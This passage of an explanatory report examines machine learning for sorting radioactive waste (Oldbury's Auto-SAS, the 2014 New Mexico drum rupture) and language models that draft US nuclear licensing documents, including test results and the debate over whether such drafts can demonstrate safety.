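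ML could make sorting cheap enough to replace the default, but it would also send some intermediate-level waste down the low-level route, which present practice prevents. If 3,000 of 10,000 mixed items are intermediate-level and a sorting system misses 1% of those, 30 of them go down the low-level route. Some of those 30 would do no harm, because their activity would average out over a full container, and a site could measure each packed container before dispatch to catch the rest. But measuring activity from outside a container is difficult, especially when a small source is in the middle of dense scrap.

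### A decision near the limit

Suppose a batch of scrap has an estimated beta and gamma activity of 10 GBq per tonne, below the limit of 12. The error in the estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 GBq per tonne. The limit is therefore one standard deviation above the estimate, and the chance that the waste exceeds it is about 16%.

To keep that chance to 5%, the site has to leave a margin of 1.645 standard deviations and accept only estimates below

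12 − 1.645 × 2 ≈ 8.7 GBq per tonne

This margin sends some low-level waste to the more expensive route. Waste whose true activity is 10 GBq per tonne belongs in the low-level category, but its estimate will fall below the 8.7 cut-off only 26% of the time, so 74% of such batches will be sent the wrong way. If a better measurement halved the standard deviation to 1, the cut-off would rise to about 10.4 and the share sent the wrong way would fall to 36%. Most of the savings from better estimates come from waste close to the boundary.

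The gain is real only if the model's stated error is accurate. If the stated standard deviation is 1 but the true figure is 2, the site will accept estimates up to 10.4, and a batch estimated at 10.4 will have a 21% chance of exceeding the limit instead of 5%.

The calculation also assumes that staff know nothing else about the waste. At Oldbury, they know that the waste for sorting comes from vaults of intermediate-level material. If batches from one vault average 20 GBq per tonne, with a standard deviation of 5, an estimate of 10 is more likely to be too low than too high. Combining that estimate with the vault data gives a best estimate of 11.4 and raises the chance of exceeding the limit from 16% to 37%. A cut-off tested on ordinary scrap would therefore let through too much waste from this vault.

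Alpha activity has its own limit and is harder to estimate from outside. If a batch just passes both tests, each with a 5% risk that the batch exceeds the limit, and the two errors are unrelated, the chance that it exceeds at least one limit is nearly 10%.

### Who bears the two errors

If a site puts waste in too low a category, the danger is mostly to people elsewhere, such as drivers, workers at the treatment plant or disposal site, and eventually the disposal site's neighbours. The sender may have to pay to recover the waste, but only if somebody discovers the mistake. If a site puts waste in too high a category, the waste takes up space in stores built for more dangerous material while it waits for a deep disposal facility that Britain has not yet built. At the authority's sites, taxpayers pay for this storage.

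By a rough comparison of the costs in the table, sending a cubic metre of waste down the low-level route saves £42,500. If the chance of a mistake is 5%, the saving equals the expected loss when each mistake costs £850,000 per cubic metre. If the chance is 16%, they are equal at about £270,000. A site that sets its risk at 5% has in effect put a price on a mistake, even if nobody has written it down. Measurements cannot determine that price, which has to cover harm to people as well as the cost of recovery. A model trained on past sentencing decisions would reproduce whatever price those decisions implied, including the habit of sending anything doubtful to the higher category.

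The authority's research chief, Melanie Brownridge, has said that robotic sorting could save hundreds of millions of pounds in storage and disposal. At the same costs, sites would have to move about 7,000 m³ of waste out of the intermediate-level category, or 5% of the expected volume, to save £300 million at 2020 prices. The results of hand sorting at Oldbury make that plausible, although the expected volume includes a lot of waste that no sorting could reclassify.

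### Auto-SAS

In June 2025 the authority announced Auto-SAS, a project to sort radioactive waste by robot at Oldbury, with up to £9.5 million over four years. ARCTEC, a partnership between the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis and the robotics company Createc, is building the system to separate low-level from intermediate-level waste retrieved from the station's vaults. *Innovation in Nuclear Decommissioning Driving Britain’s Clean Energy Future*, an article that the authority's group supplied to PoliticsHome, identifies the waste as fuel element debris, the metal parts that workers removed from fuel before sending it for reprocessing. Oldbury's fuel was clad in a magnesium alloy, so the limit on reactive metal will probably matter as much as the limits on radioactivity.

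The authority has described the sensing only as "a combination of sensors", which will categorise each item before robot arms pick it up and place it in a container. *Robots Will be Deployed to Help Clean Decommissioned Nuclear Plants*, published by Tomorrow's World Today, adds that ARCTEC's 3D scanning will help identify the items. Neither account specifies which decisions will be left to models, which to fixed rules and which to people.

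Auto-SAS builds on lessons from the earlier competition, which set more specific requirements. The waste would start in a pile on the floor and include 13 types, from steel offcuts and graphite to batteries and rubber boots. The system had to identify most of the types automatically, measure surface area and volume, and record the radioactivity accurately enough for the next site in the chain. It also had to classify waste as low-level or intermediate-level without human intervention, and refer anything it could not recognise to a supervising operator.

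These requirements suggest dividing the work between an ML model, a fixed rule and people. The model would recognise objects, such as a crumpled item in a pile, because nobody can write down rules for what every piece of scrap looks like. A fixed rule would compare the activity with 4 or 12 GBq per tonne, since training a model to imitate that rule would only add errors. People would set the margin for uncertainty and deal with the objects that the system cannot sort.

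Getting the system to refer unfamiliar objects to the operator takes extra work, because an ordinary classifier trained on 13 types assigns every object to one of them and can give a high score to something it has never seen. Developers have to add a separate test of how far an object differs from the training examples, and choose how sensitive to make it. If the system refers too many objects, operators end up doing much of the sorting again, and if it refers too few, unfamiliar objects go into the wrong container.

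In late 2026 Auto-SAS was still in its first phase, in which ARCTEC builds and tests the system away from radioactive waste. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *PROVISION OF AUTONOMOUS WASTE SORTING AND SEGREGATION Auto SAS* (2025) records a contract worth just under £5 million, apparently for this phase alone. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, gives its end date as 31 July 2027. According to Tomorrow's World Today, testing should begin around the middle of 2027. The system must then pass a factory acceptance test and the site operator's safety and design review before it can go to Oldbury for a demonstration, which PoliticsHome dates to early 2028.

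The second phase is not guaranteed either. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Automated Sort and Segregate (Auto-SAS)* (2024), an early notice to suppliers, provided for a break in the contract before that phase begins. Its aim is a large-scale demonstration with radioactive waste, still some way short of routine operation.

A second trial at Oldbury moves workers away from the hazard but still relies on them to identify each piece of waste. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* reports that staff now sort the debris in full protective equipment, reaching over thick walls with gripping tools. In the trial, an operator at a safe distance controls a robot arm that copies their movements and transmits the resistance when it grips something. This could deliver much of the safety benefit claimed for autonomous sorting without any ML, though probably less of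 the speed. The case for automated classification in Auto-SAS therefore has to rest on cost and accuracy as well as the dose it saves.

### Confirming what the camera sees

Innovative Physics, a British company, has described a sorting system in more detail than ARCTEC. In *AI-Powered Waste Intelligence* (Prendergast, 2025), the system first scans the waste bin, and the software locates objects even if others partly cover them. The software chooses which object to pick first, the arm lifts it, and the system checks that it moved as intended.

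*From Waste Chaos to Compliance* (Tanimola, 2025) describes a sorting system that identifies waste in two stages. A vision model first names the object and its material. The system then tests properties that a camera cannot see, such as density, magnetism and compressibility. A decision tree built from the site's acceptance criteria assigns the disposal route, and uncertain items go into quarantine. A database stores the images and decisions, including a picture of each item in its bin. The company developing the system plans to add laser and hyperspectral instruments, which analyse a material by the light it gives off or reflects. It claims fewer sorting errors, but its slides include no test results.

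A second sensor is useful because painted or dirty metals look alike. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 pieces of scrap, 700 are ordinary steel, 200 are stainless steel and 100 are aluminium, a reactive metal. If the vision model mistakes 10% of the aluminium for steel, ten pieces will go into the wrong container. A magnet test would reveal nearly all of these errors, because a magnet attracts ordinary steel but not aluminium, even through paint. But most stainless steel is not magnetic, so up to 200 correctly identified pieces would also fail the test.

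Density could settle most of those cases, because steel is almost three times as dense as aluminium. The system would weigh each piece and divide its mass by the volume from a 3D scan. This works for solid offcuts, but a sealed steel box full of air could have the density of aluminium, and a scan of a crumpled sheet may include the empty space in its folds. Each extra test catches some errors but also sends some correctly identified pieces to quarantine, and a trial should report how many of each.

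A second camera would add much less, because rust or paint that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Cameras also cannot detect radioactivity. Two identical lengths of pipe may belong in different categories because one carried contaminated liquid, so even if a camera recognizes every object perfectly, the radiological decision still depends on a detector and on what site staff know about the pipe's history.

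### Recording how experts decide

Much of that history exists only in people's memories. In *A framework for capturing and representing the process to classify nuclear waste*, Hume, West and Dobie (2024) set out to record it before anyone builds software. They worked on classifying the pipes and vessels in reprocessing cells before workers cut them up. These cells are shielded rooms where operators once handled dissolved fuel.

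Their method, CommonKADS, dates from research on expert systems in the 1980s. The analyst interviews specialists and breaks their work into separate decisions. For each decision, the analyst records what information the specialist uses, where it comes from and how the specialist reasons from it. The analyst then considers whether a computer could make the decision, support the person who makes it, or do neither. In an invented example, a specialist knows that a pipe carried dissolved fuel and so expects it to contain plutonium. A detector outside the pipe cannot register the alpha particles that plutonium emits, so the specialist estimates the amount of plutonium from the caesium reading and the age of the fuel. Software can do this calculation, but a specialist may still have to confirm what the pipe carried.

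Hume and colleagues start with experts for two reasons. Specialists' judgements can be subjective and too cautious, and breaking them into steps shows where the caution enters. They also consider many current AI techniques impossible to interpret, which is a serious drawback where a site has to explain its decisions to a regulator. They illustrated the framework with a laser scan of a mock-up cell, overlaid with radiation readings, and showed how a partly automated decision aid could be built from it. The work took the measurements as given, so it did not test how often such an aid would choose the right category.

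The framework is used earlier than robotic sorting, when a site can still plan its cuts to keep intermediate-level pipework apart from the rest. But it is slow to build and covers one type of facility at a time, and any mistakes in the specialists' beliefs would carry over into its rules. The two approaches could work together, with an ML model recognising objects and a recorded chain of reasoning turning the results into a sentence that a person can check.

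### The drum that ruptured in New Mexico

The most expensive waste-sentencing failure of recent years did not involve machine learning. On 14 February 2014, a waste drum ruptured underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository in New Mexico for defence waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. A small amount of radioactive material reached the surface, and 22 workers received low-level contamination. The repository received no new waste shipments for a little over three years.

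The US Department of Energy's Accident Investigation Board published its findings on the cause in April 2015. The drum came from Los Alamos National Laboratory and contained nitrate salts, which help other materials to burn. Technical guidance specified an inorganic absorbent such as zeolite clay, but the laboratory's repackaging procedure specified an organic one, and staff used a wheat-based cat litter. The mixture heated up and burst the drum about ten weeks after packing. The board traced the accident to the laboratory contractor's failure to understand and carry out the controls for the waste. It also found that managers did not properly resolve concerns that employees had raised.

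Radiation measurements would not have helped, because replacing clay litter with wheat litter does not usefully change a gamma spectrum. A camera system above the work area might have detected the wrong litter, but only if its developers had included absorbent type as a category. An LLM given both the procedure and the guidance might have flagged the contradiction between them, but someone who knew chemistry would still have had to take the warning seriously. The most dependable check would have been an ordinary rule rejecting any drum whose contents list included both nitrates and organic material. Such a rule needs no training data, but it depends on staff recording the absorbent correctly.

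Some ML systems would have repeated the error. A robot programmed from the faulty procedure would have added the wheat litter every time. The laboratory had packed hundreds of drums of these salts with organic absorbent, so an anomaly detector fitted to its records would have treated the combination as normal. A classifier trained on certified drums would have been given dangerous drums labelled as acceptable, because no accident had yet shown that the labels were wrong.

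The employees' concerns, by contrast, did reach managers, who did not respond to them. An automated warning about the same drums would have gone to the same managers. Recording the reasons for each step, as Hume and colleagues propose, might have done more. If the procedure had stated why the absorbent had to be inorganic, its editors and the people packing the drums could have checked the instruction against that reason.

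## Drafting licence and permit applications with language models

Several US reactor developers now use LLMs to help write the safety cases and other documents they need for a licence. The tools can turn a set of design documents into a long, organised draft within a day, but published tests give little information about how many errors the drafts contain or how long experts need to correct them.

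### Why applicants want faster drafts

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025), a plan for testing one of these tools, illustrates the burden with NuScale, an American developer of small reactors. The NRC's review of NuScale's application covered about two million pages and took more than 250,000 staff hours, or about 140 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year.

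Those were the regulator's hours, however. A drafting tool would reduce them only if its drafts were easier to review than the ones people write, and it would increase them if the NRC had to ask more questions. The applicant would save time on tasks such as moving design details into the required format and keeping figures consistent as the design changes.

Developers also have to write about the same reactor twice, because the US Department of Energy authorises test reactors at its own sites, the NRC licenses commercial ones, and each wants safety documents in a different form. The NRC's October 2026 rule lets applicants reuse evidence from federal demonstration projects, but they still have to show how it meets NRC requirements. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency received nearly 140 comments on the rule.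 Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared weaker independent oversight and pointed to differences in acceptable risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that safety standards would not change.

Bill Gates said in October 2026 that TerraPower, the reactor developer he founded, uses AI to check its designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, Cowboy State Daily, 2026).

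### From template to draft

The most detailed public description of the process comes from Idaho National Laboratory, which tested a Microsoft product called Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator. The tool assembles licensing documents from existing material for people to verify (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025). It performs no safety analysis, so engineers still have to calculate, for example, how hot the fuel would get in an accident.

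*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team began with a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body, which lists the sections of a safety analysis and what each should cover. For each section, the team wrote a prompt that described the content and named the documents to use. They then uploaded those documents, which included system descriptions, engineering calculations and hazard evaluations.

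The software cuts the documents into chunks, which overlap so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its context. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the prompt. The software can then look for the chunks closest to the prompt. A common measure of closeness is

similarity = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

where q is the prompt's vector and c the chunk's. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

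Several LLM agents, each with its own instructions, then share the work. One coordinates, others search and review, and another writes each section in several passes. The draft should cite the source of each statement so an engineer can check it. Engineers then correct the text, fill the gaps and take responsibility for the result.

The retrieval settings affect what the draft contains. The Idaho team generated a section on the plant's main structures many times, changing one setting at a time. The table shows some of the results, where a token is a word or part of a word.

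| Setting | Baseline | Result with a lower value | Result with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 1,200 tokens | At 300, repetitive text that neglected most structures; at 600, the most technical detail | At 2,400, one part repeated almost word for word |
| Overlap between chunks | 180 tokens | At 0, later structures missing | At 360, the opening repeated near the end |
| Most chunks taken from one document | 4 | At 1, generic text | At 8, more detail on subsystems, but also unfilled placeholders |
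| Minimum relevance | 80% | At 20%, plausible features with no clear basis in the sources | At 100%, coherent text with some details missing |

These results are only a rough guide. The team apparently generated only one version for each value in the table, though it generated three for each value of a setting not shown here, the number of neighbouring chunks. An LLM can write different text each time it receives the same prompt, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

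The bottom row shows a trade-off that other retrieval tools are likely to share. With a low relevance threshold, the draft described decontamination facilities and secondary control centres. Many nuclear sites have these, but the project's documents did not clearly support including them, and a reader who didn't know the facility would have had no reason to doubt them. With a threshold of 100%, the tool still wrote a coherent section, which is odd because that setting should have excluded almost everything if relevance means similarity. Coherent text is therefore poor evidence that the software found the right sources.

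### The Idaho evaluation plan

The laboratory issued its plan in September 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The test case was DOME, a building at the laboratory for trying out reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. The tool would write DOME's preliminary safety analysis, which describes the facility as designed, assesses its hazards and possible accidents, and explains how the operator will manage safety.

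The plan had three stages, which differed in how the tool would get the same information. In the first, staff would upload documents by hand. In the second, the tool would query a central database called DeepLynx Nexus, which would organise the documents' contents as a knowledge graph, a network of items and the relationships between them. A pump, for instance, might be linked to the system it belongs to, the requirement it has to meet and the calculation that sets its flow rate. The tool could follow those links even if the three facts were in different documents and shared few words.

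In the third stage, the database would draw on the project's live design data instead of finished documents. If an engineer changed a tank's pressure rating, the next draft would use the new figure rather than the old one from an uploaded document. But a draft could also pick up a change that nobody had approved yet, so the applicant would have to record which version of the design each draft describes.

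Sinha Roy and colleagues proposed three checks on the generated document. The evaluation team would first look for invented facts, missing content, inconsistent units and large differences between repeated drafts. Safety analysts would then score the document against a checklist and compare it with the DOME analysis that the department had already approved. Analysts who had worked on the approved version could not take part. Finally, department staff would do a mock review of a version in another template, using the criteria they apply to real submissions.

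The design is sound, especially its use of independent experts, but the plan only describes a method and contains no results. According to its summary, the approach has the "potential" to cut both document preparation and regulatory review by up to 50%. When the Department of Energy (2026) promoted AI licensing tools on 26 March, it attributed the same potential to "a recent study", in wording that closely matches the plan's summary. Readers could easily mistake the 50% figure for a measured saving.

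### What the first test found

The laboratory's first results are in the report by Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, dated 27 February 2026 and put online in July. These results cover much less than the plan.

| Planned | Reported |
|---|---|
| A complete preliminary safety analysis | One introductory chapter, for DOME with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside |
| Comparison with the approved DOME analysis | None, because the approved analysis follows an older template with a different structure |
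| Independent experts' scores against a checklist | Written comments from nuclear safety analysts |
| Mock review by department staff | None |
| Uploaded documents, then a database, then live design data | Uploaded documents and a working link to design requirements in the database |

The clearest error was in the leak limit for the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The design document limits the total leak rate to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at the test pressure, but the draft gave 10,500, a figure that appears in none of the source documents. Under the draft's limit, a containment that leaked at 8,000 would pass even though it failed the real requirement.

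The team gave the same prompt to two general chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, and both stated the leak rate correctly. The team compared only one section, scoring four qualities from 1 to 5. Claude averaged 5, ChatGPT 3.3 and the Microsoft tool 2.5. Much of the gap probably comes from the Microsoft tool's older model. It ran on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, because the government cloud had nothing newer, while the chatbots used models released in December 2025 and February 2026.

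ChatGPT scored 5 for factual correctness even though its section left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when conditions become abnormal. Omitting difficult subjects can keep factual errors out of a draft, so completeness needs to be scored separately from accuracy, as it was in this test.

Safety analysts found more errors in the full chapter. It gave the reactor's heat output as 600 megawatts, 30 times the maximum that DOME can host. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, features of other reactor types that this design does not rely on. It included few of the design's own figures. The analysts found many sections too wordy, and some still contained prompt instructions or progress messages from the software.

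A newer LLM would probably fix some of these faults but not all. The embedding model could not read tables or images, which held many of the missing figures. The function for checking consistency across sections was not working. The people who wrote the prompts were not nuclear safety specialists, and some of the reactor's design values did not exist yet. The team expected better drafts from GPT-5.1, which was due to replace GPT-4o in the government cloud, but had not tested it.

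The analysts nevertheless judged the chapter a useful starting point and estimated that drafting with the model could save about 50% of the time needed to write a safety analysis by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues in places call this saving "demonstrated" and "validated", which overstates the evidence. They did not time drafting by hand or with the model, and they based the estimate for the whole document on one introductory chapter, although the accident analyses come in later chapters.

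The laboratory intends to use the tool next on LOTUS, another test facility, where staff could time the work. The laboratory could also return to the original comparison. *Day 1 Presentations* (2026), from NRIC, the national reactor centre that runs DOME, records that the department approved DOME's full safety analysis on 13 March 2026.

### The Everstar demonstration

A second project tested converting an existing safety analysis from the department's format into the NRC's. The New York company Everstar used its AI platform, Gordian, to write the equivalent of chapter 5 of an NRC licence application. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) lists the main inputs as the preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, the site-wide analysis for Idaho National Laboratory and the DOME analysis. Gordian could also search federal regulations and the NRC's public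 document library.

Experts controlled the process through "skill modules", sets of instructions for each step. The modules specified what each section needed and how the department's categories corresponded to the NRC's, required a citation for every statement, and included self-checks. This process produced the 208-page draft in about a day.

Everstar (2026) says "expert reviewers" praised the draft's quality, rigour and depth, while the Department of Energy mentions a single expert, who checked accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar. According to a department spokesperson quoted by Nuclear News, the expert found the draft "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is a document's first issue, which engineers expect to correct.

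Gordian also flagged missing, derived or inconsistent information in the source documents, which may be more useful than the drafting. A preliminary analysis is incomplete by nature, and an applicant who learns early what is missing can start the calculations. People also easily overlook contradictions between documents, as the conflicting instructions on absorbents at Los Alamos showed. But neither the department nor Everstar has published how many gaps the source documents contained, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them Gordian found.

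The department acknowledged that the draft did not always distinguish a quantity's safety limit from its operating range. For example, a hypothetical reactor might normally heat its coolant to between 700 and 750°C and have a safety limit of 850°C. If an application gives 850°C as the top of the normal range, it removes a 100-degree margin on paper, even though both numbers are genuine and correctly cited. A reviewer who only checked that the numbers appeared in the sources would miss the mistake.

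The published accounts do not give the number of errors in the 208 pages, the time the expert spent on them, or the time others spent writing the skill modules. They do not mention a comparison with a chapter that people wrote from the same sources. FedScoop names the NRC among the project's partners, but neither it nor the department reports an NRC verdict on the draft. In March 2026 the team was still developing a way to score Gordian's output and planned a pilot with approved safety analyses, which would be a harder and more informative test than one based on a generic reactor.

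### How much time a fast draft saves

The department's comparison of one day with the usual four to six weeks leaves out most of the work that remains once a machine writes the draft. The saving for a document is

saving = 1 − (p + g + c) / m

where m is the time needed to write it by hand, p the time spent preparing prompts and sources, g the generation time, and c the time spent checking and correcting. Take m as 25 working days, the middle of the department's range. If preparation takes two days, generation one and checking ten, the saving is 48%. Making generation instantaneous would raise it only to 52%. If checking took 22 days, the saving would disappear.

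Checking could easily take that long if a draft is badly referenced. If each of the 208 pages contains five figures, and an engineer needs three minutes to trace each figure to its source, the tracing alone would take 52 hours. Judging whether the argument is right and what is missing would take more time. Good citations make the tracing considerably faster. In the Idaho comparison, Claude cited the section of the source document for each technical statement, while ChatGPT only listed the documents at the end.

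Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who uses AI daily, told Cowboy State Daily that it can get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there". He said the expert still has to examine the result and remains responsible for it. The remaining work may well take more than 10% to 30% of the time, because it includes finding the errors.

Vendors claim larger savings with less evidence. Microsoft's *AI for nuclear energy* states that Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer, cut its permitting process by 92% with the same product that Idaho tested, saving an estimated $80 million a year. Microsoft does not explain how Aalo measured the 92%, or whether it refers to drafting hours or the whole time until approval. At $200 an hour, $80 million would pay for 400,000 hours a year, far more than the NRC spent on its entire NuScale review. The estimate may include the value of starting up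 earlier, but Microsoft gives no breakdown.

Microsoft's earlier estimate had a wider range. *AI For Permitting*, Lacich's presentation for an NRC workshop, put the potential saving at 25% to 75% of the cost of compiling new permit documents, also without data. In the same slides, Idaho National Laboratory promised to quantify the error rates of such tools, but its case study described errors without giving a rate.

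In August 2026 NuScale Power (2026) announced that it was deploying an assistant from the software company Nuclearn, after a proof of concept showed that it could cut the time needed to find relevant information by as much as 80%. That figure is probably the best case, and the company did not publish the average. In November NuScale Power (2026) extended its use of Gordian, another tool, to licensing, quality assurance and other departments after a pilot with unspecified "efficiency gains". A company that expands its use of a tool after trying it presumably found it useful. That is better evidence than a vendor's estimate, but it does not show how accurate the documents are.

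### Search assistants for plant staff

Unlike applicants, operators of existing plants already have a licence, but they have to find information in decades of procedures, reports and correspondence. Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, spent about 15,000 hours a year on such searches, according to an estimate in The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). That is about eight full-time jobs. Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, supplied the plant's search assistant, which the plant described as a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker".

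Atomic Canyon used a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train its search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents, so that they would learn the industry's vocabulary. In August 2026 it made a version called NIVA available to commercial plants across North America through three industry organisations (Atomic Canyon, 2026). One part of NIVA answers questions and cites the source records. Another searches reports of past events at other plants by meaning as well as keyword. A troubleshooting guide was still in development. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that plants tried the assistants for six months before the launch.

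Uptake appears to be wide. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, an article on a Chinese technology site, cites a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the opportunity to integrate AI into their operations in 2026 and that most accepted. Nuclearn told the magazine that it had more than 65 US partners. These figures measure access to AI and don't show how much each plant uses it. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, did not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term.

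A wrong answer from a search assistant can still influence a decision. Suppose an engineer asks whether other plants have had trouble with a certain valve. The assistant finds four reports of minor leaks and summarises them correctly, but misses a fifth about a valve that jammed. The engineer can check all four citations without learning that the fifth report exists. To measure this risk, a plant could ask the assistant questions for which experienced staff already know all the relevant reports, then count how many it finds. Neither Atomic Canyon's launch announcement nor NuScale's announcement about Nuclearn includes such a figure.

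### Environmental documents and facilities other than reactors

Applicants also have to describe a project's effects on its surroundings, such as water use and wildlife. Microsoft began its presentation to the NRC workshop by arguing that environmental permit reviews take years and cost a great deal. Lacich suggested three uses for the company's tool: drafting documents, answering specialists' questions about large document sets, and checking applications against the regulations for missing information before submission.

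The third use carries the least risk. If the software wrongly reports a gap, a specialist loses a few minutes. If it misses one, the application is no worse than it would have been, as long as staff still do their own check. Drafting is riskier because an error stays in the document unless someone removes it. The presentation included no results for environmental documents, so it does not show how well the tool does any of the three tasks.

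Most of the published work concerns reactors, although operators of other nuclear facilities have to write similar documents. Idaho National Laboratory has said that Microsoft's tool can generate reports for any nuclear facility that the NRC licenses or the Department of Energy authorises. The department says that the laboratory is also developing its own AI tools, which could be used for fuel fabrication plants, and Nuclear News lists licensing for such plants among the longer-term uses envisaged for Gordian's approach. As of late 2026, no developer appears to have published a test on the safety case of a fuel plant, a waste store or a disposal site.

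Good results on reactors would not necessarily carry over to fuel plants or waste stores. In the Idaho test, the draft included features of reactor types other than the one in the source documents. A fuel plant has no reactor core, and its main dangers include an accidental chain reaction in a vessel of the wrong shape and the release of toxic chemicals. If the LLM's training text and the search library contain far more about reactors than about fuel plants, a draft could include reactor systems the plant doesn't have and neglect the hazards it does have. The same could happen with waste stores, which also often have poor records of what they hold.

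The published work closest to these other activities concerns transport. *Draft Feasibility Assessment for Use of AI in Preparing Transportation Safety Analysis* (Carpenter-Graffy and Maheras, 2026) considers using LLMs for reports on moving very small reactors by road or other means. Such a report must show that the package will withstand impact and heat, contain its radioactive material, shield people from radiation and prevent a chain reaction. Its writers must cross-check each of these subjects against federal regulations, previously approved documents and experts' comments, which makes retrieval attractive. This preliminary assessment from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory proposes a method.

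## Whether a generated document can show that a facility is safe

A licensing document is meant to show that a facility is safe, and a draft can look like one without showing this. Critics argue that no one should rely on an LLM to show that a facility is safe. Developers reply that engineers still do the thinking and the LLM only writes it up.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide by the British regulator ONR for its inspectors, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety". A claim is a statement the licensee has to show is true. The argument is the reasoning behind the claim, and the evidence is the calculations, test results and records that the reasoning relies on.

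A hypothetical store holds 60 canisters of waste, each giving off 2 kW of heat. Fans cool its concrete vault, which would weaken if it got too hot.

- Claim: if the fans stop, staff can restore cooling before the concrete reaches its temperature limit.
- Argument: at 120 kW the concrete takes 48 hours to reach the limit, and staff can fit a spare fan within 36.
- Evidence: a thermal calculation, a timed drill with the spare fan, and records of each canister's heat output.

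A document about this store can give an argument and a reference for every claim and still contain a wrong figure. It can also be correct even though the people who wrote it do not understand the hazard. Someone could copy out all the right figures without knowing that hotter canisters would shorten the 48 hours, and would then have no reason to object if the operator wanted to accept them.

LLMs can already produce well-formed documents. The dispute is about correctness and understanding.

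### The argument against generated documents

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, published the main argument against LLMs in nuclear licensing in November 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Licensing documents are a means to an end. Producing them makes the people responsible for a risk understand and control it.
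2. LLMs make errors that developers cannot eliminate. The errors are hard to spot because the text is convincing and reviewers tend to trust it.
3. Even a minute mistake in licensing can have catastrophic consequences.
4. Generative AI is therefore unfit for this work. Checking its output properly would probably take longer than writing without it.

AI Now Institute's later *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* builds on that conclusion and calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting. AI Now Institute's *Nuclear* also makes other demands, such as restoring the NRC's independence and refusing to expand nuclear power for the benefit of AI firms, but the case for the ban does not depend on them.

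The first two premises support separate objections, one about errors and one about understanding. More accurate LLMs would weaken only the objection about errors, because a company could still submit a flawless document about a plant that nobody on its staff understood.

### Whether writing produces understanding

British safety principles require licensees to demonstrate that they understand and control their hazards. Guerra and Khlaaf infer that a company defeats the purpose of licensing if it has a machine write its licensing documents. They give the example of a 2024 Microsoft proposal in which the user asks a model to explain a diagram from a plant's licence renewal application, an explanation that a qualified engineer would not need.

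Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, leaves open whether people produce good safety cases because they struggle with them or despite the struggle. The effort may be how they come to understand the plant, or it may be a nuisance that automation would spare them. Bloomfield calls much of the work of assembling a justification "knitting", but suggests that editorial problems can lead to sudden insights. For example, an engineer who cannot write a clear sentence about the 48 hours may discover that nobody has decided how warm the concrete is when the fans stop.

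Much of the understanding must come from the analysis, though. The engineer who calculated the heating of the vault learned what determines the time available, and typing the result into a report adds little. Graydon and Lehman (2025) make a related point in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, drawing on NASA's experience of safety-critical aircraft systems. They argue that thinking is the hard part and that nobody can automate it away, so they ask how much a company can save by automating "some typing". An LLM that only did the typing would do little harm but also save little work, so if the developers' tools save half the work, they have probably removed some of the thinking too.

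It makes more sense to use an LLM for the descriptive parts of a safety case than for the safety argument. Descriptions of the site, lists of standards and accounts of the organisation mostly restate what people have settled elsewhere, so they need less thought to write. The argument consists of the fault analysis and the demonstration that each safety measure works and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. But figures in the descriptions need as much checking as the argument does, because the argument can depend on them. The whole argument about cooling, for example, depends on the number of canisters in the store.

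ONR expects the licensee to understand the safety case, including its assumptions and limits, and to have the technical ability to act on work that others produce. It does not require the licensee's own staff to write all of it, and consultants already write many safety cases under these expectations.

Safety cases written by people are not always good. ONR reproduces lessons from the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the aircraft's operators at its base did not know that its original safety case existed. He listed failings common to poor safety cases, including routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and paperwork so mechanical that secretaries had sometimes prepared it. People can evidently write a safety case without understanding the hazards,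 so the critics are comparing LLMs with a standard that human authors do not always meet.

That is a poor defence of LLMs, because many of the failings arose from people treating the document as the goal, and a tool that writes 208 pages in a day makes that easier.

Gaps in an application can also warn a regulator about the applicant. In January 2022 the NRC denied an application from Oklo, a reactor developer, because the company had not supplied enough information despite repeated requests, audits and meetings. Guerra and Khlaaf cite this as a sign that Oklo did not know what an application required. If an LLM had filled the gaps with plausible general text, the NRC might have taken longer to discover the problem.

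### How accurate the models are

Some of the critics' evidence is out of date. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a November 2024 test in which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-4o and a Claude model short factual questions, and both got fewer than half right. The models answered from memory, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The result is weak evidence of how accurate a current LLM is when given the source document.

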